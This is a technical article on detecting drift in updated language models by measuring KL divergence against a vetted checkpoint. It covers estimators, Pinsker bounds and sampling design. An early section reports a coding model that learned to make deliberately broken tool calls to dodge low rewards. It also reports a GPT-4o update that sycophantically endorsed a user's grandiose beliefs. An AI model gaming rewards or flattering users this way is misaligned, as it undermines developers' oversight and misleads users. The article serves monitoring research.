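# Measuring language-model drift by KL divergence on a fixed set of prompts

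## What is measured: a vetted model, its updated copy and a fixed set of prompts

Language-model drift is the change in a model's output distribution when its developer continues training it after release. One way to measure drift is to compare the current version (the updated model) with a saved copy of the version that passed the developer's tests (the vetted checkpoint). This involves running both on the same fixed set of prompts (the reference set) and computing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities they assign to possible responses. The result is a single number that is zero when the two versions assign identical probabilities on the reference set and grows as those probabilities differ more.

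Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced KL divergence in 1951. Its use to limit how far a language model changes comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's preferences between answers and uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), researchers first applied such a penalty to dialogue agents well before large language models became popular.

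A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to one and together are called the next-token distribution. To generate a response, the software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the text before it.

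Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and, for simplicity, that the answer can only begin with "Sorry" or "Sure". The vetted model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. After some weeks of further training, the updated model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The chance of a compliant opening has doubled, but someone who reads one answer from each version will most likely see two refusals. If the software always picks the most likely token, both answers will always begin with "Sorry". Comparing the probabilities shows the change immediately, whereas comparing texts might take dozens of samples.

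Developers have commercial reasons to keep training a model that people already use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does this with its coding model, Composer. The company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the model, turns them into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights and ships a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. In a live comparison with users, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. For Tab, a model that suggests code, Cursor reported that it took 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint and collect data for the next training step.

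Composer also learned unwanted habits from the same loop. Cursor at first threw away training examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose on hard tasks to avoid a bad score. The reward also led the model to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This would have sharply reduced the editing rate, but staff caught it through monitoring and changed the reward.

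Cursor runs each new checkpoint through regression tests before release, but such tests find only what someone thought to test for. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. In an exchange that Lambert reproduces, the model endorsed a user's feeling of being both a god and a prophet. Measuring KL divergence requires no answer key or grader, and it can detect a change that no test author foresaw. On its own, the measurement doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters.

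Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, used the measure in this way on three models of about a billion parameters or fewer, small enough to run on a laptop. After each round of fine-tuning, they compared the new checkpoint with the original on a held-out reference set. In some cases, they found harmful changes that task scores alone did not reveal.

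### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions A and B over the same outcomes, the definition is

$$\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B)=\sum_{x}A(x)\,\log\frac{A(x)}{B(x)}$$

To compute KL(A‖B), we take the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under A to its probability under B, weight it by the probability under A, and sum the results. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Statisticians use the log-ratio to measure how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another, so KL(A‖B) is the average evidence, per sample drawn from A, that the sample came from A rather than B.

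In the example of the dangerous request, with the average taken under the updated model,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{updated}\,\|\,\text{vetted})=0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1}=-0.0942+0.1386=0.044$$

and with the average taken under the vetted checkpoint,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{vetted}\,\|\,\text{updated})=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.8}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2}=0.1060-0.0693=0.037$$

Single terms can be negative. The sum never is.

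Here the two directions nearly agree because the change is modest. They differ much more when one version often produces an output that the other almost never does. Suppose the updated model produces some output with probability 0.1, and the vetted checkpoint produces it with probability 0.0001. Then KL(updated‖vetted) is 0.60 nats, while KL(vetted‖updated) is only 0.10. If the output is even rarer under the vetted checkpoint, the first figure grows without limit, but the second stays at about 0.105 because an average under the vetted checkpoint hardly ever includes the new output. The two figures swap if the updated model almost never produces something that the vetted checkpoint produced a tenth of the time.

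KL(updated‖vetted) therefore penalises new habits, and KL(vetted‖updated) penalises lost ones. The usual penalty in RLHF averages over outputs from the model being trained, as Lambert explains, so it most heavily penalises outputs to which the starting model gave low probability. KL(updated‖vetted) is the natural choice for a developer worried about behaviour that never appeared in testing. Losing a refusal can also count as a new habit, because the model now complies instead. If a model used to refuse 99.99% of the time and now refuses 90% of the time, its rate of compliance has risen from 0.01% to 10%.

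KL divergence also doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so when a model changes in many small steps, its total divergence from the vetted checkpoint can exceed the sum of the divergences between successive checkpoints. Suppose the next update moves the probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.3. Measured as KL(new‖previous), the first update gives 0.044 nats and the second 0.028, for a total of 0.073. Measured against the vetted checkpoint, the model after both updates has a KL of 0.154 nats. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the change, so ten equal steps in one direction produce about a hundred times the KL of a single step. If each update is small, a developer who compares each checkpoint only with its predecessor will see only small values, however much the model has changed overall, which is why it makes sense to keep one vetted checkpoint and measure every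 later one against it.

### From one token to a whole response

The figures so far are token-level KLs, which compare two next-token distributions after the same preceding text. Users receive whole responses, and sequence-level KL compares the two versions' distributions over those. The definition is the same, but x now ranges over every possible response. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this set is infinite, so nobody can expect to compute the sum exactly for modern models. In practice, one estimates it by sampling responses and averaging, which introduces sampling error. With many prompts, the usual figure is the average of the KLs for each prompt.

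A chain rule connects the two levels. Write $y$ for a response, $y_t$ for its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for everything before that token, the prompt included. Since the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, the log-ratio of two models is a sum:

$$\log\frac{A(y)}{B(y)}=\sum_{t}\log\frac{A(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{B(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

KL(A‖B) is the average of the left-hand side over responses drawn from A. The right-hand side can be averaged in two stages. First hold the context $y_{<t}$ fixed and average over the next token, drawn from A's distribution at that point. By definition, the result is the token-level KL in that context. Then average over the contexts, which also come from A, because A wrote them. Adding up the positions gives

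$$\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim A}\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(A(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,B(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

So sequence-level KL is the expected sum of token-level KLs, over contexts sampled from the model named first. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves this for responses up to a maximum length, and Tang and Munos (2025) give the same identity for responses of random length in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. The end marker counts as a token, so the sum also covers differences in where the two versions stop.

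KL is averaged over responses sampled from the model named first, and the choice of that model can change the result by a factor of about ten. In a variant of the dangerous-request example, the vetted checkpoint opens with "Sorry" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time, while the updated model splits 80 to 20. After "Sorry", the two versions continue identically. After "Sure", the vetted checkpoint gives vague advice and the updated model gives working instructions, and the token-level KLs over the rest of the response add up to 10 nats in either direction. KL(vetted‖updated) is then 0.18 nats for the first token plus 1% of 10 nats, or 0.28. KL(updated‖vetted) is 0.43 plus 20% of 10 nats, or 2.43. Most of the difference between the versions is in responses that begin with "Sure", which the vetted checkpoint rarely produces, so responses sampled from it will mostly miss that difference.

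### Stored responses and fresh ones

This determines what a developer has to keep and what it has to redo after each update. For KL(vetted‖updated), the contexts come from the vetted checkpoint, which never changes, so the developer can sample its responses to the reference set once, store them, and run each new version over the stored texts. This is fast because a model can score a finished text in a single pass, whereas it must write a new one token by token. The responses take up little space, but storing the full next-token distributions takes far more. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token response comes with 50 million probabilities, so it will often be simpler to keep the vetted checkpoint's weights and run it again.

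KL(updated‖vetted) needs fresh samples after every update because the contexts must come from the updated model. That model generates new responses, and the vetted checkpoint then scores them. This takes extra computation, and it also means that the values for two successive updates are computed on different texts.

Amini and colleagues show how to reuse samples from a slightly older version of a model by weighting each response by its probability under the current version divided by its probability under the old one. In principle, the same method can estimate KL(updated‖vetted) from the vetted checkpoint's stored responses, but the weights become extreme as the versions differ more. A response whose log-probability has risen by 5 nats gets a weight of about 148, so a few responses can dominate the average. Weighting also cannot account for kinds of responses missing from the stored sample.

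Sampling contexts from one model and computing KL with the other model as the first argument does not work either. Tang and Munos found a mistake of this sort in a popular training loss, which in effect lowers KL(starting model‖trained model) at each token, but on contexts that the trained model wrote. The result does not correspond to any sequence-level divergence.

Human text, such as an encyclopedia article, gives neither direction of the KL divergence. The average of the token-level KLs over the article is a good measure of how differently the two versions predict it, and it conveniently uses the same contexts for every model. But neither version wrote the article, so the chain rule does not apply, and the average does not support any definite conclusion about the responses that users will get. In the example above, a text without a compliant answer to a dangerous request would not include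 the contexts where the versions differ.

### The first token, the mean or the sum

Two developers who measure the same pair of models can publish very different numbers, depending on which tokens they count and what they divide by.

Paula and colleagues look only at the next token after each prompt and average KL(updated‖vetted) over the reference set. Because the prompt is the only context, they don't need to sample, and one pass through each model gives the KL exactly in both directions. By the chain rule, the sequence-level KL is at least as large as the first-token KL, since the later tokens add only non-negative terms.

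The divergence over the full response can be much larger than the first-token reading, which leaves out every later token. The first token also often reflects the form of an answer more than its content. In the experiments, the training targets were bare option letters or final numbers, and after the third task one model, Gemma 3 1B, reached a first-token reading of about 8.0. Some of that may come from a new way of opening an answer. Conversely, two versions could begin every reply with the same polite phrase and then differ, and the first-token reading would not include the difference.

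Taking the mean per token over the whole response makes short and long answers comparable, but it dilutes differences confined to a few tokens. If two versions differ by 0.43 nats at the token that decides between refusing and complying, and nowhere else in a 500-token response, the mean is below 0.001 nats. Reporting only "mean KL" is also ambiguous, because the term fits both the average of the per-answer means and the average over all tokens. For a 10-token answer at 0.1 nats per token and a 990-token answer at 0.001, the first is 0.05 nats per token and the second is 0.002.

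Summing the per-token KL over a response gives the sequence-level KL, which grows with length. Even a mean of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, compared with 0.5 nats over 50. Long answers therefore dominate any average of these sums over a reference set. An update that only makes the model wordier can also raise KL(updated‖vetted) without changing the per-token figure. Stored responses avoid this problem because their lengths are fixed.

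A small shift near the beginning of a response changes the context for everything that follows. In reinforcement learning, developers cap how far the model may move at each token. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that early shifts contribute more to the error because more of the response depends on them, so a single cap for all positions is loose for long responses. A monitoring threshold on the mean KL divergence per token has the same weakness because it weights early and late tokens equally.

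### How far a behaviour can move

A developer who reads 0.02 nats, or 5, will want to know what the figure implies about refusals, or insults, or anything else that users would notice. Pinsker's inequality supplies part of an answer. For a given prompt, let S be any set of responses, for instance all those that count as refusals. Then

$$|A(S)-B(S)|\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B)}$$

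where KL is the sequence-level divergence in nats. In words, no behaviour's probability on that prompt can differ between the two versions by more than the square root of half the KL. The inequality covers every behaviour that one can recognise from the response, including those that nobody has thought of yet, and few other measurements offer that.

At 0.02 nats, the formula gives the square root of 0.01, which is 0.1, so no behaviour can have become more or less frequent by more than 10 percentage points. This limit is informative but not tight. In the two-token example, KL(vetted‖updated) of 0.037 gives a limit of 13.5 points, and the true change was 10. Above 2 nats, the formula gives values greater than 1, which are uninformative because no probability can change by more than 1. At 5 nats, it gives 1.58. A related bound, the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, always stays below 1, but at 5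 nats it still allows a change of 99.7 points.

Long responses push realistic readings out of the useful range. At 0.01 nats per token, a response reaches 2 nats after 200 tokens. To guarantee that no behaviour moves by more than 10 points over 500 tokens, the mean would have to stay below 0.00004 nats per token. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in training, where the classical bound on the error of an update grows with the square of the response length. For 4,096 tokens and at most 0.0001 nats at each, that bound allows an error of 1,677 in a reward that can never exceed 1. The same figures add up to at most 0.41 nats, for which Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter limit: no behaviour moves by more than 45 points, though few developers would find that reassuring.

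The left-hand side of the inequality is the same whichever version comes first, so KL in either direction gives a valid limit, and the smaller KL gives the tighter one. A developer who can't draw fresh samples after every update can therefore use stored responses from the vetted model to estimate KL(vetted‖updated), which limits even new behaviours.

For behaviours that were already very common or very rare, a tighter bound than Pinsker's is available. Grouping responses into refusals and everything else cannot increase a KL divergence, so the KL between the two refusal rates is at most the KL between the full distributions. If the vetted checkpoint refuses a request 99.9% of the time and KL(vetted‖updated) is 0.02 nats, the updated model must still refuse at least about 97.6% of the time, whereas Pinsker would allow a drop of 10 points. If KL(updated‖vetted) is 0.02 instead, the minimum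 is about 98.8%, because that direction penalises new behaviours more heavily.

KL divergence can be large even when the model's conduct has not changed. It can reach 5 nats with the same refusal rate, because small changes in phrasing over hundreds of tokens add to the total just as changes in conduct do.

Pinsker's inequality also holds for each prompt separately, but the published figure is nearly always an average. If the average over 1,000 reference prompts is 0.02 nats, every prompt may be near 0.02, or 999 may be unchanged and one may be at 20 nats, where the updated model could be doing something entirely different. Keeping the individual values takes no extra computation and shows which case applies.

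Averaging can also hide a large change within a single prompt. Li and colleagues prove that no limit on sequence-level KL limits the largest token-level KL. In their example, two models differ by 1 nat in a context that arises with small probability p and agree everywhere else, so the sequence-level KL is p. If the context arises in one response out of 10,000, the sequence-level KL is 0.0001 nats, and by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any behaviour on that prompt changes by less than one percentage point. But a user whose message recreates the context will meet the changed behaviour every time.

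## A film-review model: how sampling estimates of KL divergence behave

Estimates of sequence-level KL from sampled responses vary from one run to the next, and the amount of variation depends on both the formula and the number of samples. Amini and colleagues compared several formulas on a small model they had trained to write positive film reviews. One formula, common in RLHF software, gave results about sixteen times as variable as the simplest one. It could well have been the better choice if training had changed the model less.

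Here p is the model that generates the responses and q is the other model, so the quantity to estimate is KL(p‖q). In the film-review experiment, p is the updated model and q is the vetted checkpoint.

### Why an exact calculation is out of reach

Even when responses are short, the sum over all of them has too many terms to compute. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in the experiment, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens.

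Such a sum can still be feasible to compute if many of its terms share structure. Amini and colleagues give the example of deterministic finite-state automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Many texts lead such a machine to the same state, after which its probabilities are identical, so an algorithm can process those texts together. This doesn't work for a transformer, the design behind most current language models, because its next-token distribution can depend on every earlier token. The general problem is provably hard even for non-deterministic automata, which are still far simpler than a transformer.

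The probability of any one finished response, however, is easy to compute under both models. Monte Carlo estimation needs only these probabilities. It samples M responses from p, computes some quantity for each, and averages the results. The estimator is unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the KL divergence. Its variance measures how widely its estimates scatter, and averaging M independent samples divides the variance of a single-sample estimate by M.

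### Formulas built on the log-ratio

The plain estimator averages log(p(y)/q(y)) over the sampled responses. It is unbiased because KL(p‖q) is defined as the mean of this log-ratio under p. But the log-ratio for a single response is negative whenever that response is more likely under q than under p.

In the two-token example, "Sorry" and "Sure" have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 under the updated model, and 0.9 and 0.1 under the vetted checkpoint. A sampled "Sorry" contributes −0.118 and a sampled "Sure" contributes 0.693. The standard deviation of one sample is 0.324, more than seven times the mean of 0.044. A developer needs about 5,300 samples to reduce the standard error to 10% of the mean. With ten samples, the estimate is negative 38% of the time.

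Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, proposed two alternatives that use the ratio r = q(y)/p(y). The simpler one averages ½(log r)² over the samples. This value is never negative, whichever model gives the sample higher probability, so the estimates scatter much less when the models are close. But its mean is a different divergence, which approximates KL only when p and q are close. In the two-token example the mean is 0.054, which is 21% too high, and taking more samples doesn't reduce this error. Schulman measured the bias on pairs of normal distributions and found it to be 0.2% at a true KL of 0.005 nats and 25% at 0.5 nats.

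The other alternative is r − 1 − log r. The term −log r is just the plain log-ratio. The added term r − 1 has a mean of zero, because

$$\sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}-1\right)=\sum_y q(y)-\sum_y p(y)=1-1=0$$

so the estimator remains unbiased. It also can't be negative, since log r never exceeds r − 1. Statisticians call such an added term a control variate: it has a known mean and tends to be high when the original quantity is low, so the two partly cancel each other's fluctuations.

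| Estimator | Value for "Sorry" | Value for "Sure" | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, −log r | −0.118 | 0.693 | 0.044 | 0.324 |
| Squared, ½(log r)² | 0.007 | 0.240 | 0.054 | 0.093 |
| Non-negative, r − 1 − log r | 0.007 | 0.193 | 0.044 | 0.074 |

With the non-negative estimator, about 280 samples give the 10% standard error that took 5,300 with the plain one.

The non-negative estimator helps most when drift is small, and its advantage shrinks as the models diverge. When the true KL was 0.005 nats in Schulman's test, the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate was 20 times the true value with the plain estimator and 1.42 times with the non-negative one. At 0.5 nats, the figures were 2 and 1.7. Small drift is the hardest to measure with the plain estimator because, for normal distributions like his, the number of samples needed for a 10% standard error is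 about 200 divided by the KL in nats, which is 40,000 samples at 0.005 nats and 400 at 0.5.

Amini and colleagues prove a result that shows when the help runs out. The covariance of −log r and r − 1 is always −KL(p‖q) − KL(q‖p). It follows that adding r − 1 lowers the variance only if

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)<2\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big]$$

In the two-token example, the left side is 0.0625 and the right side is 0.162. For Schulman's normal distributions, the condition fails once the KL exceeds about 0.63 nats. Multiplying r − 1 by a weight other than 1 can make the method work even then, but the best weight depends on the variance of r, which the developer also has to estimate.

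Schulman also gives a formula for the opposite direction, KL(q‖p). It averages r log r − (r − 1) over samples from p, so one batch of responses can be used for both directions. In the two-token example, it correctly averages 0.037. Multiplying log r by r makes the estimate even more sensitive to responses that q favours much more than p.

A KL formula copied from training code may give the wrong drift measurement, because training needs the gradient of KL (how it changes as the weights change) and a drift measurement needs its value. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) lists which estimators get each one right. The squared version gives the correct gradient for KL(p‖q) but the wrong value. The plain and non-negative versions give the correct value, but differentiating them directly gives the wrong gradient.

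### Averaging over the next token

All these formulas use only the probabilities of the tokens that the model happened to sample. But both models compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, and the Rao-Blackwellised estimator uses them all. It takes a sampled response, computes the exact token-level KL at each position and adds up the results:

$$\hat K=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid y^{(m)}_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid y^{(m)}_{<t})\big)$$

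The contexts are still random, because they come from the M sampled responses. By the chain rule, the average over contexts is the sequence-level KL, so the estimator is unbiased. It also cannot be negative, because no term in the sum is negative. In the two-token example, the prompt is the only context, so the estimator gives exactly 0.044 without sampling.

The name refers to a theorem by C. R. Rao and David Blackwell. Suppose a quantity X depends on a context T and on some further chance. Its variance then splits into two parts:

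$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid T]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(X\mid T)\big]$$

X is the log-ratio of the sampled token at one position, and T is the text before it. Replacing X with its average given T removes the second part of the variance. That part is never negative, so the variance cannot rise.

The same does not always hold for the sum over a whole response, although Amini and colleagues state as a theorem that it does. Adding one token to the two-token example gives a counterexample. After "Sorry", the updated model always continues with "but", to which the vetted checkpoint gives a probability of 4/9. After "Sure", both versions continue identically. Any answer the updated model can write is then twice as likely under it as under the vetted checkpoint. The probabilities are 0.8 against 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.4 for answers with "Sorry", and 0.2 against 0.1 for the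 rest. The plain estimator therefore always returns ln 2, or 0.693, and has zero variance. The Rao-Blackwellised estimator returns 0.855 after "Sorry" and 0.044 after "Sure", with a standard deviation of 0.324.

The Rao-Blackwell theorem still applies at each position, but the log-ratio at one position can offset the KL at later ones, and averaging over the token removes this offset. The published proof does not account for this because one step replaces independent copies of the response with a single response, which ignores the covariance between positions. The counterexample works only because the token that became more likely under the updated model happens to lead to a context where the two versions agree, though. In the film-review experiment, the Rao-Blackwellised estimator had the lowest variance of all the estimators.

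Summing over the vocabulary adds little computation. To produce a next-token distribution, a model with internal vectors of length d, often in the thousands, already needs about d operations per vocabulary token, plus the work of the earlier layers. The sum adds only a few operations per vocabulary token.

### The film-review results

Amini and colleagues took a copy of GPT-2 already trained to write film reviews on IMDB data and trained it further with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For each training prompt, they sampled four reviews, formed all six possible pairs, and used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive review in each pair.

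To test the estimators, they took 512 reviews from outside the training set and cut each off after 2 to 8 tokens. The trained model completed each opening 4,000 times. They computed every estimator from the same completions, in groups of 1, 5 or 10 per prompt, and recorded how much the average over the 512 prompts varied from one group to the next. The figures below are in nats, with one standard deviation after the ± sign.

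| Estimator | 1 sample per prompt | 5 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Non-negative (weight 1) | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Control variate with estimated best weight | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellised | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

These standard deviations are small partly because averaging over 512 prompts divides them by about 22.6. For one completion of one prompt, the typical standard deviation is about 3.6 nats with the plain estimator, 2.5 with the Rao-Blackwellised one and 57 with the non-negative one. One Rao-Blackwellised sample therefore gives about the same precision as two plain samples. The gain is smaller than in the two-token example because most of the remaining variance comes from the contexts. Some reviews contain many positions where the two versions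 of the model disagree, and others do not.

The non-negative estimator does badly because training made negative reviews rare. A negative review is unlikely under the trained model but quite likely under the original, so r is enormous when one is sampled. If a review is 22,000 times as likely under the original model, it adds −10 to the plain estimator's sum and about 22,000 to the non-negative estimator's.

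In a simplified version, suppose the original model wrote a negative review half the time, the trained model writes one once in 10,000 reviews, and the reviews are otherwise the same. The true KL is 0.692 nats. A single-sample estimate has a standard deviation of 0.09 with the plain estimator and 50 with the non-negative estimator. In two thirds of 4,000-sample runs, no negative review appears and the non-negative estimator averages 0.193. If exactly one appears, the average is 1.44.

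The non-negative estimator's mean was also low in the experiment, 6.28 instead of 6.76. It differs from the plain estimator only by the term r − 1, so r must have averaged about 0.52 instead of its true mean of 1. Amini and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability in computing r, but missing the rarest reviews could produce the same shortfall. If log-ratios were normally distributed around 6.76 nats, they would need a standard deviation of 3.7 for r to average 1, close to the 3.6 in the experiment. Half of the average of r would then come from reviews that together turn up about once in 8,500 samples, and the experiment had 4,000 samples per prompt.

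Amini and colleagues estimated the best weight on r − 1 from 1,000 samples. With that weight, the control variate has almost no effect, because the variance of r is so large that the best weight is close to zero, which leaves the plain estimator. They also tried the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which weights each distinct response by its chance of appearing in the sample, and its results matched those of the plain estimator. They did not include Schulman's squared estimator, which would have averaged at least 22.8 nats, because the mean of a square is never below the square of the mean, and half of 6.76² is 22.8.

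For drift monitoring, the main danger is that the non-negative estimator is usually too low and looks stable until a rare response appears. With KL(updated‖vetted), it becomes unreliable when an update nearly removes something the vetted checkpoint often did, as in the film reviews. With KL(vetted‖updated), it becomes unreliable when an update makes common something the vetted checkpoint almost never did, which is a change a developer would especially want to notice.

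Applying the formula to each token and adding the results is much safer than applying it to the whole response, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios, and moderate differences multiply into extreme ones. If four tokens are each ten times as likely under q and the rest are equally likely, r for the response is 10,000 and the estimator returns 9,990. Applied to each token and summed, it returns 27. Zhang and Ba note that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, uses the token-level version. This version is also unbiased, by the chain rule. Still, a developer who can read the full next-token distributions has little reason to prefer it to the exact sum.

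KL values from training logs may also be too low because of an error that Amini and colleagues found in common open-source libraries. These libraries reweight responses from an older version of the model but still take the log-ratio of that older version to the starting model. On average, the logged value is therefore lower than KL(current‖starting) by exactly KL(current‖older), which is small when the two versions are close.

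### Keeping only the most likely tokens

Computing the exact sum at each position requires the full next-token distribution from both models. A developer who only measures drift can compute the sum for one position and discard the probabilities before moving to the next. But memory is a constraint in training, or when the developer stores the vetted checkpoint's distributions for later use.

Since a few tokens usually hold most of the probability, one can sum over only the k most likely tokens under p and ignore the rest. This truncated sum is biased, sometimes badly. With k = 1 in the two-token example, the sum includes only the term for "Sorry" and gives −0.094 instead of 0.044, because it omits the +0.139 contributed by "Sure".

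Zhang and Ba remove the bias by sampling from the remaining tokens, which they call the tail. Their method draws one tail token z according to its probability under p and multiplies its log-ratio by the tail's total probability:

$$\hat K_t=\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}p(j)\log\frac{p(j)}{q(j)}+\Big(1-\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}p(j)\Big)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$$

This estimator is unbiased for any k. At k = 0 it is the plain single-token estimator, and when k equals the vocabulary size it is the exact sum. Memory use grows with k, so a small k saves nearly all the memory the exact sum would need.

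Dropping the tail term removes its sampling noise but brings back the truncation bias. In a simulation by Zhang and Ba, the truncated sum gave more accurate gradients than the full, unbiased method only up to a certain number of samples. They suggest keeping the tail term when k is small and considering dropping it when k is large. Models trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions with a search engine, using k = 32, averaged 42.2% correct without the tail term and 42.3% with it. But a model can train equally well on a slightly wrong penalty, so those scores don't show that the KL values were accurate. A reference set of 1,000 responses with 500 tokens each has half a million positions. Averaging over that many removes most of the tail term's sampling noise but not the truncation bias, which favours keeping the tail term for measurement.

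The maximum bias depends on how much probability lies outside the top k. *TROLL* (2025), which uses truncated distributions to limit updates in reinforcement learning, derives a bound for keeping 256 of 151,936 tokens. If the omitted tokens hold at most 0.001% of the probability, a truncated KL of 0.05 nats means a true KL of at most 0.0508. This difference of up to about 0.0008 nats is negligible for one token, but it could add up to 0.38 nats over a 500-token response. The bound assumes the worst case, in which q gives an omitted token the smallest probability the number format can represent, so the usual error will be much smaller.

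Truncation does not always save time. In *JuDi* (2026), which uses KL to compare a draft model's tokens with a larger model's during generation, the full-vocabulary calculation ran 1.8 times as fast as the fastest truncated version. Finding the k largest probabilities still requires searching the whole vocabulary, and graphics processors handle a simple sum more efficiently than a search.

Storage is the better reason to truncate. A developer who uses KL(vetted‖updated) can store only the vetted checkpoint's top 32 probabilities at each position, which for a 500-token response means 16,000 numbers instead of tens of millions. Grouping all other tokens into a single outcome then gives a KL between zero and the true value, but it misses any shift of probability among the grouped tokens. For KL(updated‖vetted), the stored list may be of little use because the updated model's most likely tokens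 may not be on it.

Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) studied the same storage problem in distillation, where a small model learns from a large model's saved outputs. They proved that saving only the top probabilities gives the small model a biased picture of the large one's distribution, and they instead saved a random sample of tokens with weights that make it unbiased. This carries over to KL(vetted‖updated), which equals

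$$\sum_j v(j)\log v(j)-\sum_j v(j)\log u(j)$$

where v is the vetted checkpoint's distribution and u the updated model's. The first sum does not involve the updated model, so the developer can compute it once and store a single number per position. The second is linear in v, so unbiased estimates of v give an unbiased result. In the opposite direction the formula contains the logarithm of v, and the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is itself biased.

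### More prompts or more responses per prompt

The ± figures in the film-review results measure how much the average would vary if the model completed the same 512 openings again. They do not include the variation from choosing 512 different openings. A developer who wants to know how far the model has drifted on users' requests in general has to account for both sources of variation.

Suppose the reference set holds P prompts, randomly drawn from the requests of interest, with M independent responses to each. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of the true KL between prompts, and σ_w the typical standard deviation between responses to the same prompt. The variance of the overall average is then

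$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{PM}$$

More responses per prompt reduce only the second term, and more prompts reduce both.

The film-review experiment gives a σ_w of about 3.6 nats for the plain estimator. Amini and colleagues don't report σ_b, so we assume 2 nats for illustration. With 512 prompts and one response each, the standard error is 0.18 nats. Ten responses per prompt reduce it to 0.10, and even infinitely many would leave it at 0.09. Spreading the same 5,120 responses over 5,120 prompts gives 0.06. If extra prompts take no effort to obtain, one response per prompt is always best for a fixed number of responses.

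Good prompts can be expensive, however, especially if experts have to write or check them. If a new prompt costs c times as much as a response, the most efficient number of responses per prompt is about

$$M=\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_b}\sqrt{c}$$

With the same standard deviations and a prompt that takes as many resources as 100 responses, that comes to 18 responses per prompt. The Rao-Blackwellised estimator reduces σ_w to 2.5 and the number to about 12. Better estimators shift the balance towards more prompts because they reduce σ_w but not σ_b.

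When the developer cares about individual prompts, sampling more responses per prompt is better than adding prompts, which does not make the estimate for any one prompt more precise. A single plain sample has a standard deviation of 3.6 nats, so it gives a very imprecise estimate for its prompt. Reducing the standard error for that prompt to 0.5 nats takes about 52 plain samples or 25 Rao-Blackwellised ones.

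The same goes for tracking one fixed reference set over time. Every reading uses the same prompts, so variation between prompts adds no noise, and adding new prompts would make the latest reading incomparable with the earlier ones. If the responses from the vetted checkpoint are also stored and reused, two readings of an unchanged model will agree, apart from numerical noise. That agreement is not evidence of accuracy, because an unlucky set of stored responses will distort every reading in a way that repeating the measurement won't reveal. Sampling a second set from the vetted checkpoint and comparing the two results will reveal the distortion.

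First-token KL, which Paula and colleagues used, has no sampling error, so σ_w is zero and only adding prompts can make it more representative. For estimates that involve sampling, the developer needs at least two responses per prompt to separate variation between prompts from variation among responses to the same prompt. The variance among those responses gives σ_w². Subtracting σ_w²/M from the variance of the prompt averages gives σ_b². With only one response per prompt, the developer can still compute a valid standard error for requests in general by dividing the standard deviation of the P estimates by √P, but cannot tell whether the spread comes from the prompts or from chance in the responses.

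## Commercial model endpoints tracked every hour: telling a real change from noise

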